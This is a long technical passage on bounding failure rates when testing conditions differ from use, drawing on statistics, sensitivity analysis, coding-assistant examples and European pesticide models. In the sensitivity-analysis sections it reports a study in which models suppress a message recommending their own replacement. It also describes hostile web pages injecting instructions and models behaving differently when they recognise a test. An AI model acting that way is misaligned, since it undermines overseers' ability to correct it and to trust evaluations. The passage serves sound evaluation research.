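If q is the same in testing and in use, each term in R(D) equals the matching term in R(P) multiplied by o/t. Replacing all these ratios with the largest one can only increase the total, so

R(D) ≤ max(o/t) × R(P)

For example, suppose database changes make up 1% of the tests but 10% of use, and 4,602 clean tests have shown that R(P) is below 1 in 1,000. If no other class's share grows by a larger factor, the bound loosens tenfold, to about 1 in 100. The risk could actually be that high, because the tests can't rule out that the system fails only on database changes, and on one in ten of them. It would then fail on 1 in 1,000 tasks in testing and 1 in 100 in use.

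A class that was missing from the tests has t = 0, so the inequality gives no bound. But even if the system failed on every task in that class, the class would add only its own share of use to the failure rate. This limit is useful if the class makes up 0.1% of use, but not for the coding company, whose whole deployment belongs to an untested class.

Even for classes it has tested, the company has a small margin. Its 1,000 tasks gave an upper limit of 1.05%, so a ratio above about 1.9 would push the bound past 2%.

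For q to stay the same, the mix of tasks within each class must also stay the same. If "web tasks" in testing involve only harmless documentation pages, while customers' tasks also involve hostile pages, q for web tasks will be higher in use. The company could split the class in two, but then it would need tests and usage figures for both halves. Using finer classes makes it more plausible that q stays constant, but leaves more classes with few tests or none.

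Testers can also choose a mix of demand types that does not loosen the bound. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe a stress test that over-represents the demand types on which the system fails more often but leaves the demands within each type unchanged. The system's failure rate in this test is at least as high as in use, so the test is a conservative proxy. If testers know only which types were harder for earlier systems, however, the inequality holds for expected failure rates but may not hold for the system they are testing.

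### Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a new profile

Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for a changed operational profile directly from the number of tests in each class. They keep the other conditions of the standard calculation, including independent results and no failures, and take each class's failure probability to be the same in testing and use. They consider every combination of class failure probabilities that would produce a clean record with probability of at least α. From these, they take the combination with the highest overall failure rate under the new profile. To a close approximation that errs on the safe side, the result is

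R(D) ≤ max(o/n) × ln(1/α)

where n is the number of tests in a class. In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use.

The scale factor is again the largest ratio of use share to test share. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret it as a loss of relevant tests. With a factor of ten, 4,602 tests count as about 460 for the new profile, because the assessor must discard most of the tests in the over-represented classes.

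In one example, 3,000 clean tests are divided among five classes, the smallest of which has six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1% at 95% confidence. If any class's share of use could be up to ten percentage points higher than expected, the smallest class could make up 10.2% of use, which would raise the bound to 4%. This is because six clean tests can't rule out a failure probability of 39% in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

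An assessor who is unsure of the profile can keep the bound low by adding tests in advance. The number of extra tests for a class is the total number of tests times the uncertainty in the class's share, here 3,000 × 0.1 = 300.

| Extra tests | Highest bound if any share may be ten points too low |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 300 in the smallest class | 0.2% |
| 300 in each of the five classes | 0.1% |

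The last option keeps the original bound but requires 50% more tests in total. If tests are added only to the smallest class, the bound is then weakest for another class. Protecting against very rare classes takes fewer extra tests. If there are 50 of them and each needs at least five tests, this adds no more than 250 tests to a programme of 4,600.

If the assessor knows only that no class's share of the profile exceeds some ceiling, every class needs (ceiling/target) × ln(1/α) failure-free tests. For a ceiling of 20%, a target of 0.1% and 95% confidence, that is about 600 tests per class.

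These calculations are easy to get wrong. Bishop and Povyakalo show that an earlier published formula for the same problem is valid only in special cases and gives a bound far below the true one in their example. Their own bound depends on a complete list of classes and a limit on how much each class's share can change. A developer might base that limit on the shift between old and new user traffic.

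### The domain adaptation bound

Machine-learning researchers have a more general bound, which doesn't need a list of classes. Ben-David and colleagues proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories. For example, the coding assistant's scaffold might use a classifier to label each command as dangerous or safe. For a classifier h, the bound is

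ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here S stands for the source, the conditions of the test, and T for the target, the conditions of use. The terms have the following meanings:

- **ε_S(h) and ε_T(h)** are the classifier's error rates in testing and in use.
- **½d(S, T)** measures how different the inputs are. Any two classifiers of the type under consideration disagree on some share of test inputs and some share of inputs in use. This term is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of classifiers.
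- **λ** is the lowest combined error, in testing plus in use, that any single classifier of that type could achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d(S, T) higher in use than in testing. In testing, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

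The company can estimate the first two terms on the right before a full release. It needs correct labels for the test commands, but only unlabelled commands from customers, perhaps from a small pilot. (The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the difference from a limited sample.)

To calculate λ, however, the company needs correct labels for customers' commands so that it can measure error rates on them. This is another case of the extrapolator's circle, because with enough of those labels the company would not need the bound.

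Unlabelled data can't show that λ is small, because the inputs may look the same while the correct labels change. Suppose a software package was harmless when the company ran its tests, but an attacker later took it over. The command to install it is the same, but the correct label has changed from safe to dangerous. If the correct label changed for every command, a classifier that made no errors in testing would get every command wrong in use. The difference term would be zero, λ would be 1, and the bound would allow an error rate of 100%.

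The difference term can also make the bound useless. If some pair of classifiers disagrees on nearly all of the customers' commands and almost none of the test commands, ½d(S, T) is close to 1. This is a problem for flexible models such as large neural networks, which can often tell two sources of text apart. Even in the example where one class grows from 1% to 10%, the difference term could be as large as nine percentage points. A test error rate of 0.1% would then give a bound of 9.1%, compared with 1% from the ratio of shares.

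### When a new system replaces a proven one

Assessors often have evidence beyond the tests. When a new system replaces one that has worked well for years, engineers may have good reasons to think the new one is no worse. The EU rule on similarly safe models relies on such a claim, as do the American approval process for medical devices "substantially equivalent" to existing ones and the French rule that changes to a railway must keep it at least as safe. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much this kind of claim adds to test results.

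In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, a statement of how likely each possible failure probability is, and updates it as test results come in. Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only the few beliefs they can defend and calculate the worst result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs would give.

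Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 and knows nothing more about it. The remaining 1% of doubt includes the possibility that the system fails every time, so its expected failure probability could be as high as slightly over 1 in 100.

In one case that Littlewood and colleagues calculate, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 11%. After ten tests without failure, it is at most 0.51%, and after 1,000, at most 0.104%. These figures are averages over the assessor's beliefs, not bounds that hold with a stated confidence.

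Further testing hardly helps, because the worst case never falls below 0.1%. Under the stated beliefs, both systems could fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, and no finite number of clean tests can rule that out. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to state a further belief about the old system. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.0037%.

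Littlewood and colleagues warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for a new system, even when the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. This prior is conservative before testing, but too optimistic once the new system has completed tests without failures.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the old system fails on either 1 in 10 demands or 1 in 10,000, with equal probability. If the new system has the same two possibilities, 1,000 clean tests practically rule out the higher rate and leave an expected failure probability of 1 in 10,000. But a new system that is "no worse" could also fail on 1 in 1,000 demands in the case where the old one failed on 1 in 10. This lower failure rate is harder to detect, because a system with it passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time. Clean tests therefore don't rule it out, and the expected failure probability is 3.6 times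 higher.

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system is used in new surroundings. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the inertial platform, a navigation unit that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. The belief that conditions in the new rocket would be no more demanding for the unit proved wrong.

### More good news, less confidence

Salako and colleagues extend the method to bounds with a stated confidence. In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city, the proxy configuration, and wants to deploy it in another. It wants to claim that the car has fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. For each city, the company is 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal a hundred times stricter. It is also 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in the second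 city as in the first.

Salako and colleagues derive a formula for the minimum guaranteed confidence in the claim about the second city. If the car has not yet driven there, this minimum rises with clean miles in the first city until it peaks at 94% after 460 million miles. It then falls, reaching about 86% after 10 billion.

Such a long record suggests that the car is even safer in the first city than the engineering goal requires. The company's stated beliefs allow its 5% doubt about the second city to apply in exactly that case. If the company finds that absurd, it has to add, and support with evidence, a belief that rules it out, such as that a car with an exceptional record in one city is very unlikely to be dangerous in the other.

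Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a single system and show how much the number of tests needed depends on the prior. If all failure probabilities are equally likely before testing, an assessor needs 4,602 tests without failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly.

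They then replace this complete prior with a partial one, in which the assessor gives probabilities for only three ranges: up to 1 in a million, 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Each range has the same probability as before, but the assessor doesn't specify how it is spread within the range. The number of clean tests needed rises to 46,861. Most of the original assessor's confidence came from spreading probability evenly over the top range, where most values are so high that a few clean tests rule them out. The partial prior allows almost all of that probability to be on a value low enough that thousands of clean tests wouldn't rule it out.

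The method also covers systems that fail during testing. The assessor keeps the earlier results and assumes that repairing the fault has not made the software more reliable, which is more cautious than starting again from zero. After one failure, the assessor needs 9,229 tests in total with the complete prior and 52,320 with the partial one. With only two ranges, a single failure would reduce the guaranteed probability of handling the next 46 demands to zero, however many successes came before or after it.

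## How does sensitivity analysis test the substitution, and what can it miss?

A statistical bound for new conditions depends on assumptions about how those conditions differ from the tests. Sensitivity analysis examines these assumptions by varying them. The coding company can move its proxy configuration step by step towards the deployment, or vary the inputs of a mathematical model of the risk, and see how much the result changes. If the failure rate stays below 2% throughout, the case for the substitution is stronger. If the rate goes above 2%, the company knows which difference to study next.

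### The procedure

The analysis has four steps:

1. List every factor on which the proxy and the deployment differ. For the coding assistant, these include web access, session length and the instructions that customers write.
2. Give each factor a plausible range. Sessions might last from ten minutes to eight hours, and the assistant might reach no websites, a few approved ones or all of them.
3. Vary the factors, first singly and then jointly, and measure or calculate the failure rate each time.
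4. Check whether the conclusion, here a failure rate below 2%, survives every combination, and find out which factors moved the result most.

The last step contains two tasks. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues define "uncertainty analysis" as finding out how widely a result can vary, and "sensitivity analysis" as dividing that variation among the inputs. Many fields call both tasks "sensitivity analysis". A bound depends mainly on how widely the result can vary, but dividing up the variation shows the company where more testing would help.

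Sensitivity analysis is most useful for the parts of the deployment that the company can't reproduce or doesn't yet know. For example, nobody can say before release how many hostile web pages the assistant will come across. The company can put hostile instructions on one test page in a thousand, then on one in ten, and see whether its conclusion changes.

### A danger that appears only in combination

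Suppose that a second coding assistant has this failure rate:

risk = 0.01 + 0.3xy

Here x is 1 if the assistant has web access and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 for long sessions and 0 for short ones. Perhaps hostile web pages do damage only in long sessions.

| | Short sessions | Long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 1% | 1% |
| Web access | 1% | 31% |

The company starts from short sessions without web access. Adding web access leaves the failure rate at 1%, and so does lengthening the sessions without web access. The company might conclude that both differences are harmless and release an assistant that, with web access and long sessions together, fails in almost a third of its tasks. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a plain-language article by Saltelli in UABDivulga, compares this kind of risk to a chemical reaction that explodes only for particular combinations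 of inputs.

The result of a sensitivity analysis can depend on which configuration testers start from. If they started from long sessions with web access, either shortening the sessions or removing web access would cut the failure rate from 31% to 1%, and the company would notice at once. But testers usually start from the proxy, which tends to be the milder configuration.

### How little a one-at-a-time design covers

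In a one-at-a-time analysis, analysts set every factor to a standard value, change one, return it to that value and then change the next. With two on/off factors, this covers three of the four combinations, but with ten it covers only eleven of 1,024.

Saltelli and Annoni give a geometric version of this argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), which Saltelli and colleagues repeat in their review. The possible combinations of three factors, each with a continuous range, form a cube. An analyst who starts in the centre and moves one factor at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube's volume. With ten factors, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the rest remains unexplored.

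Strictly, any finite set of tests covers none of the volume, however widely analysts scatter the points. The argument is still useful because it shows that a one-at-a-time analysis never goes near the corners, where several factors are extreme at once.

Varying one factor at a time is adequate if the effects add up, because the effect of a joint change is then the sum of the separate ones. But one-at-a-time results can't show whether the effects add up. A global analysis varies the factors together, for example by drawing random combinations. Saltelli and colleagues also count a one-at-a-time analysis as global if it is repeated from many starting points.

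Global designs don't require testing every combination of settings. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) examined systems in which an AI model looks up documents before answering. The systems differed along eight dimensions, and 167 configurations were enough to estimate all the separate effects and the interactions between all 28 pairs. But some combinations occurred only once, which makes individual interaction estimates less precise. The experiment also left out one setting, so it provides no evidence about systems that use it.

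*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives more relaxed advice on testing AI systems. It acknowledges that components interact, but holds that a sequence of one-factor comparisons is "usually enough to find the first unsupported attribution". That is reasonable for checking whether a component such as memory deserves the credit for a better score, because one failed comparison is enough to refute that claim. But a company that wants a bound has to rule out every dangerous combination, and a series of reassuring one-factor comparisons doesn't do that.

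### Dividing up the variation with Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', measure how much of the variation in a result comes from each factor and how much from factors acting together. For web access, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[R | x]) / Var(R)

Var(R) is the variance of the risk when all factors vary. E[R | x] is the average risk when web access is at setting x, taken over all settings of the other factors. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the company fixed web access at one setting.

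Suppose that web access and long sessions each have even odds of being present, independently of each other. The second assistant's four configurations are then equally likely, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The average risk is (1% + 1% + 1% + 31%) / 4 = 8.5%, and the variance around it is 0.016875.
- Without web access, the average risk is 1%. With it, the average is 16%. The variance of these two averages is 0.005625, which is one third of the total.
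- Session length has the same index by symmetry, so it also accounts for one third.
- The remaining third belongs to the interaction, meaning the effect of the two factors together beyond their separate effects.

A factor's total index adds all of its interactions to its first-order index. Both factors here have a total index of two thirds. The two indices add up to more than one because the interaction counts towards both. They show that both factors matter, which the one-at-a-time analysis missed.

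A total index close to zero suggests that a factor needs no further attention. The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists finding such factors as one standard use, along with testing how much a decision depends on its assumptions.

The indices have two drawbacks for setting a bound. First, they give shares of the variance but don't show how large it is. If the 0.3 in the formula were 0.003, every index would be the same, but the highest risk would be 1.3% and the company could deploy. Second, they depend on how likely each feature is to be present. If web access and long sessions each had a one-in-ten chance of being present, the first-order indices would fall from one third to one eleventh, and the interaction would account for the rest of the variance. The risk for a customer who uses both would still be 31%.

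A factor that explains little of the variance can also have large effects in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, yet on one benchmark the same scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that the standard calculation requires independent factors and a single-number result. Customers who allow web access may also run longer sessions, in which case those factors wouldn't be independent. With independent factors, a total index can't be smaller than the first-order index, which is part of it. But in *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a study of how economically organisations use AI models, one measure had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. The study attributes this to a moderate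 correlation between that measure and another, and treats its indices as approximate.

The number of runs required is another obstacle. A common method needs N × (d + 2) runs for d factors, where N is often in the hundreds or thousands. With seven factors and N = 500, that is 4,500 runs. If each run is slow, analysts may fit a fast approximation of the model, called an emulator, and analyse that instead. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) gives an example of an emulator built from 1,000 runs of a material strength model. An emulator is also a substitute, so its accuracy needs checking too, especially at the corners.

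### How large would the gap have to be?

When the company can't defend any particular range for a factor, it can use a tipping-point analysis. This means working backwards from the decision to find how large the gap between test and use would have to be to overturn the company's conclusion.

The first assistant failed 0.5% of its test tasks, and the company can tolerate 2%, so the conclusion fails if the failure rate in use is more than four times the rate in testing. This is only correct if the measured 0.5% is exact. If the true rate in testing is 1.05%, the upper confidence limit, the conclusion fails if the rate in use is more than 1.9 times as high.

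The company can now ask its engineers whether long sessions and web access could together quadruple the failure rate, which is a more specific question than whether the tests are representative. Two changes that each double the odds of failure would raise the rate by nearly that much, from 0.5% to 1.97%, using up almost the whole allowance.

A tipping point can also apply to the operational profile. Suppose the second assistant fails in 31% of tasks that combine web access with long sessions and in 1% of all others. If such tasks make up a share s of use, its overall failure rate is 0.01 + 0.3s, which reaches 2% when s is one in thirty. The company could compare that threshold with the share in records from a pilot, or keep s at zero by stopping the assistant from using the web in long sessions.

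The calculation doesn't show how large the gap is. If the tipping point were a hundredfold rise, rough evidence might be enough to rule out a rise that large. For a fourfold or twofold rise, the company needs measurements from configurations close to the deployment.

### What analysts do in practice

Official guidance has long called for more than one-at-a-time analysis. The European Commission's 2009 impact assessment guidelines, quoted in slides by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2010), mention how key parameters "interact". In the same slides, JRC criticises most sensitivity analyses for varying one factor at a time.

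For their 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues searched a database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, mathematical models and uncertainty, and found about 6,000. They selected the twenty most cited from each of 19 subject areas. They read 324 articles and kept 280, discarding 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one factor.

| What the review recorded | Share of articles |
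|---|---|
| One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis | 34% |
| Global sensitivity analysis | 41% |
| Method unclear, or no sensitivity analysis | 25% |
| Model clearly linear | 7% |
| Model clearly nonlinear | 61% |
| Linearity unclear | 32% |

According to the abstract, 42% of the highly cited papers failed to explore the space of inputs properly. In the 2017 preprint by Saltelli and colleagues, 42% is the share of one-at-a-time analyses among all one-at-a-time and global analyses. In his article for UABDivulga, Saltelli cites a higher figure, 96%, from an earlier study that searched papers for the names of global techniques. That method misses simple global analyses, such as scatterplots of random runs, so the review based on reading the papers is better evidence.

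Even so, "false" is a strong word for what the review found. Saltelli and colleagues classified methods but did not redo the analyses to see how many conclusions would change. Some nonlinear models may have interactions too weak to matter. Still, the review shows that even a much-cited sensitivity analysis may never have tested the combinations on which a bound depends.

Moving one factor at a time is attractive partly because the results are easy to interpret, since any change must come from the factor that moved. Global analyses, which vary several factors together, also crash models more often because they try unusual combinations. Saltelli and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the crashes reveal errors. For an AI company, a test run that breaks the scaffold is similarly useful if customers could create the same conditions.

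### Varying twelve factors at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, applied a global design to AI behaviour in *Propensity Inference*. They studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. In one of their eleven simulated environments, a model picks out important workplace messages for a chief executive, and the unsanctioned action is to suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the model.

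Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve factors, including whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with people's aims, whether someone will review its actions, and when the scenario is set. Each factor had two to eight settings, giving about 7.4 million combinations. Varying one factor at a time from a single starting point would have covered 42 of them. The researchers instead set every factor at random in each run, so every run provided evidence about all twelve. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

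To estimate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression:

odds of unsanctioned action = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The constant b sets the baseline, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting. A factor therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are set to. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. When a goal or goal conflict had a clear effect on a model in a particular environment, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. The name of the tag in which the model wrote its reasoning had very little effect. An evaluator choosing a proxy should therefore take more care to match the deployment's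 goals and instructions than its formatting.

Interactions between factors are the weak point for a bound. The regression has no terms for them, and Järviniemi and colleagues ran only one exploratory test, which found no significant evidence that the fact that an action would succeed mattered more when certain other factors were present. They did not look further because interaction estimates are less certain, many interactions would probably average out across models and environments, and interactions are likely to be smaller than the factors' separate effects.

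The first reason is sound. With equal numbers of tests in four configurations, an interaction has twice the standard error of a separate effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many tests. The second reason makes sense for a study of general patterns, but a company deploying one model in one environment can't rely on averages over others. The study's own results also show that the environment matters. Leaving out four environments in which the "unsanctioned" action was arguably acceptable greatly shrank the effects of goals and goal conflicts for the more capable half of the models.

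Still, drawing combinations at random protects against some interactions even when the regression ignores them. If the company fits the same kind of regression to equal amounts of data from all four configurations of the second coding assistant, it gets 30% for long sessions with web access, close to the true 31%. The regression would give 1.9% for each factor alone, where the true figure is 1%, but the company would see the danger because the dangerous combination was in the data. A combination that requires six or seven particular settings would be much rarer in a random sample and easier to miss.

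Järviniemi and colleagues also checked how well the regression fits. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran the same configurations 30 times each and estimated how predictable the behaviour was from the configuration. A regression with extra factors specific to each environment captured about half of what was predictable on average, and the twelve-factor version often captured much less. Interactions between factors may explain some of the rest. In at least one case, they think the gap came from a random choice of documents that neither regression included.

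The study can't supply a failure rate for any deployment. In the first versions of the environments, the models typically showed no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers rewrote the environments until some appeared. They also increased the share of settings that they expected to cause trouble. The overall rate of 21% reflects those choices. The researchers focus on relative effects mainly because changes in behaviour help them distinguish between competing explanations for it.

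### Factors, ranges and errors that stay fixed

A sensitivity analysis covers only what the analysts decide to vary, and Saltelli and colleagues stress that uncertainty in the remaining assumptions goes unexplored. If the coding company forgets that the deployed assistant keeps a memory between sessions, varying web access and session length will not show what the memory does. This is structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the assessment includes the right processes. It also affects physical models, such as groundwater models that left out a process.

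The choice of input ranges can also decide the outcome. An honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of results, and Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's worry that analysts then "massage" the inputs until the result looks better. They add that regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to deter regulation, while regulators tend to play it down. The incentive reverses when a company has to prove its own product is safe, because narrow ranges then make approval easier. The same issue arises in pesticide regulation, in choosing how realistic the inputs should be. An outside party could set the ranges, or the company could publish them before it runs the tests.

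Finally, a result can be stable and wrong. Suppose the company's automatic grader checks whether the code works but not whether the assistant has leaked a password. The measured failure rate might stay near 0.5% in every configuration while leaks become more common in each new one. Adding more test tasks would not reveal the leaks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink as testers add questions and repeat runs from the effects of the chosen model, scoring method and temperature (a setting for how random the model's answers are). Testers can reduce those effects only by averaging over several choices. If they don't, they should report how much the result depends on the choices they made.

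The company can therefore include the grader among the factors it varies. It can also plant a few leaked passwords in the test records and see whether the measured failure rate rises. If it doesn't, the rate stayed at 0.5% because the grader misses failures. However, the company can only plant kinds of errors that somebody has thought of. The rate could also stay low even with a sound grader if the model recognises every configuration as a test and behaves more carefully.

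## Did Europe's standard pesticide scenarios bound the concentrations found in water?

Before approving a new pesticide, European regulators calculate its concentration in water for standard fields and streams. This proxy configuration was meant to give higher concentrations than most real fields and streams. After approval, researchers can sample water to check whether the calculated concentration was an upper limit. For insecticides, measured concentrations exceeded it more often than intended, although industry scientists dispute that the comparison was fair.

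### The four steps

The scheme comes from FOCUS, a European forum that coordinates the models used for pesticides. It produces a predicted concentration, which regulators compare with the concentration that aquatic life should be able to tolerate according to toxicity tests. Assessors work through up to four steps, and a product that fails an early step can still pass a later one:

1. **Step 1** is an extreme worst case. It ignores the crop, the climate and the time of spraying, and puts the pesticide into a still ditch 30 cm deep.
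2. **Step 2** keeps the ditch but allows for repeated spraying, breakdown of the substance, the region and the leaves that catch some of the spray.
3. **Step 3** uses ten "realistic worst case" scenarios, standard settings that should be worse than most real ones without being extreme. Each has its own soil, slope and weather, and a pond, ditch or stream. Six represent drained fields and four represent runoff over the surface.
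4. **Step 4** adds protective measures, such as unsprayed or planted strips beside the water.

FOCUS assumed that the ten scenarios cover about a third of the EU's farmland. It claimed that the scenarios' highest prediction would reach at least the 90th percentile of exposure, a bound that no more than 10% of real situations would exceed.

The steps save work because fairly harmless products can pass the crude calculation, and only doubtful ones need the detailed models. But this means that decisions about the more dangerous products depend on the least conservative steps. *Regulatory FOCUS Surface Water Models Fail to Predict Insecticide Concentrations* (Knäbel, Stehle and colleagues, 2012) examined 29 approved insecticides with public risk assessments. The assessments relied on step 4 for 20 of them and on step 3 for another four.

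### A comparison with 122 measurements

Knäbel and colleagues compiled 122 insecticide concentrations from 22 field studies, 77 of them in water and 45 in sediment. The samples date from 1995 to 2007 and came from France, Germany, Italy, the United States, South Africa and Argentina, mostly from small streams. Knäbel and colleagues then ran the FOCUS models for the same substances and crops. Where several crops or scenarios could apply to a site, they generally used the highest prediction, which made the predictions more likely to exceed the measured concentrations.

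| Calculation | Prediction too low, water | Prediction too low, sediment |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4% | 0% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 13% |
| Step 3 | 23% | 42% |
| Step 3 with inputs adapted to the site | 43% | 78% |
| Step 4 | 31% | 49% |

At step 3, 18 of the 77 water measurements exceeded their predictions. If each measurement had an independent 10% chance of exceeding its prediction, 18 or more would do so in only about one in 2,000 such comparisons. Several measurements often came from one study, though, so they weren't fully independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. They also weren't a random sample of European streams. Researchers tend to look for pesticides where they expect to find them, which could make exceedances look more common than they are.

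The median prediction was more than ten times the measured concentration at step 3 for water, and about a hundred times at step 1 for water and sediment together. Higher predictions did not go with higher measurements at any step. A proxy whose errors vary this widely can give a bound only with a large margin.

The timing of the samples also mattered. Researchers took 49 of the 77 water samples in response to events such as heavy rain, and the step 3 prediction was too low for 18 of these, or 37%. These were the only exceedances, so none of the other 28 samples exceeded its prediction. Insecticide peaks in small streams are brief, so a programme that samples on fixed dates will miss most of them and could make almost any model look protective.

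Knäbel and colleagues recommend that regulators either rely on step 1 or apply a general safety factor of about 10 to the results of steps 3 and 4. In their data, this factor would have reduced the exceedances in water from 23% to 4% at step 3 and from 31% to about 6.5% at step 4, which meets the 10% target in both cases. However, the factor comes from the same measurements, so only new data could show whether it is large enough.

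A larger dataset on fungicides gave a similar result. *Fungicide Field Concentrations Exceed FOCUS Surface Water Predictions* (Knäbel, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared the models with 417 measurements from 56 studies. Measured concentrations in water were higher than predicted in 12% of cases at step 3 and 23% at step 4. With only European studies and the 90th-percentile concentration of each substance, these figures rose to as much as 25% and 43%.

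### Why realistic inputs gave less protection

For the "site inputs" row of the table, Knäbel and colleagues replaced the standard assumptions with what the field studies reported about spraying, weather, slopes and streams. Even with this better information, the predictions still bore no relation to the measurements. The share of predictions for water that were too low rose from 23% to 43%, and about a quarter were now less than a tenth of the measured concentration.

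The likely explanation is that two errors partly cancelled each other out. Suppose a model leaves out part of the runoff, which makes its predictions five times too low, while its worst-case inputs make them ten times too high. The prediction is then twice the true concentration, so it is still an upper bound, though regulators don't know why. If they correct the inputs but not the model, the prediction falls to a fifth of the true concentration.

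Knäbel and colleagues identify several flaws in the models that could make predictions too low. The runoff model spreads each day's total at 2 mm an hour, so 16 mm of runoff takes eight hours to reach the stream. In a violent storm, much of it could arrive far sooner and cause a higher peak. The models also add a fixed 20% for pesticide from fields upstream, regardless of conditions there, and they can't simulate runoff and drainage at the same time. Predictions were worst for pyrethroids, insecticides that cling to soil particles, and the runoff model handles soil erosion poorly. These flaws create structural uncertainty, which no choice of inputs would remove. When the team tried other published values for how strongly some substances bind to soil, the share of predictions that were too low hardly changed.

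Realistic inputs can reduce protection even without such flaws, as a much simpler model shows. Scharlach, Boström and colleagues (2026), in *Confronting pesticide exposure predictions from different models to observations*, tested a Swedish method that consists of one equation:

predicted concentration = f × D × M × F / (N × q)

- **f** is the share of the land draining into the stream that farmers spray, normally set at 20%.
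- **D** is the yearly dose per square metre.
- **M** is the share of the dose that reaches the water, set at 1%.
- **F** is the fraction that stays in the water and does not stick to sediment.
- **N** is the length of the spraying period, set at four weeks.
- **q** is the weekly runoff, set at 1 mm.

Scharlach and colleagues compared the model's predictions for 59 substances with the highest concentrations measured in small German streams. With f, the share per crop group, set at 20%, the predictions were too high by a factor of 4.7 on average (geometric mean), but they were too low for 13 substances. Land-use maps showed that the average share was 4.4%. With that value, the average error almost disappeared, but the predictions were too low for 32 substances. A model that is right on average will often be too low about half the time, so its predictions are poor upper bounds even when they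 are good estimates. Scharlach and colleagues suggest that regulators could use an accurate model and apply an explicit safety factor.

They also warn that the equation may work for the wrong reasons. Its runoff value implies almost no rain over the four weeks, but the samplers collected water only after the stream had risen at least 5 cm.

A simpler model can perform better than a more complex one. *Aquatic Exposure Predictions of Insecticide Field Concentrations Using a Multimedia Mass-Balance Model* (Knäbel, Scheringer and colleagues, 2016) calculated concentrations for 466 insecticide measurements from European waters. Its model tracks how a substance is distributed between water, soil and other parts of the environment, and needs far fewer inputs than FOCUS. The model was more protective than FOCUS and better at predicting which concentrations would be high. Its performance seemed to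 improve when field data replaced worst-case conditions. Using more realistic inputs is therefore not harmful in itself, but it is risky when the worst-case inputs compensate for errors in the model.

### The case for the defence

*The European regulatory system for plant protection products* (Schriever, Jene and colleagues, 2025) defends the scheme. Its seven authors work for the pesticide manufacturers BASF, Syngenta and Bayer and for Industrieverband Agrar, a German industry association. Their employers have an interest in the outcome, but readers can check the arguments against the original data.

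The most direct objection comes from a 2012 comment by Bach and Hollis, who accepted only three of the 22 field studies as a fair test of FOCUS. Those three studies contained 17 measurements of two insecticides. The others came from outside the EU or mentioned pesticide sources that FOCUS does not model, such as farmyard drains, returning irrigation water, roads and pest control in buildings.

Excluding the foreign data makes the models' results worse, although the objection to those data is reasonable in principle because the scenarios describe European soils, weather and farming. Knäbel and colleagues had already analysed the EU measurements separately, and 8 of 24 (33%) exceeded the step 3 prediction in water, compared with 23% for the full set. The European fungicide results were also worse than the overall ones.

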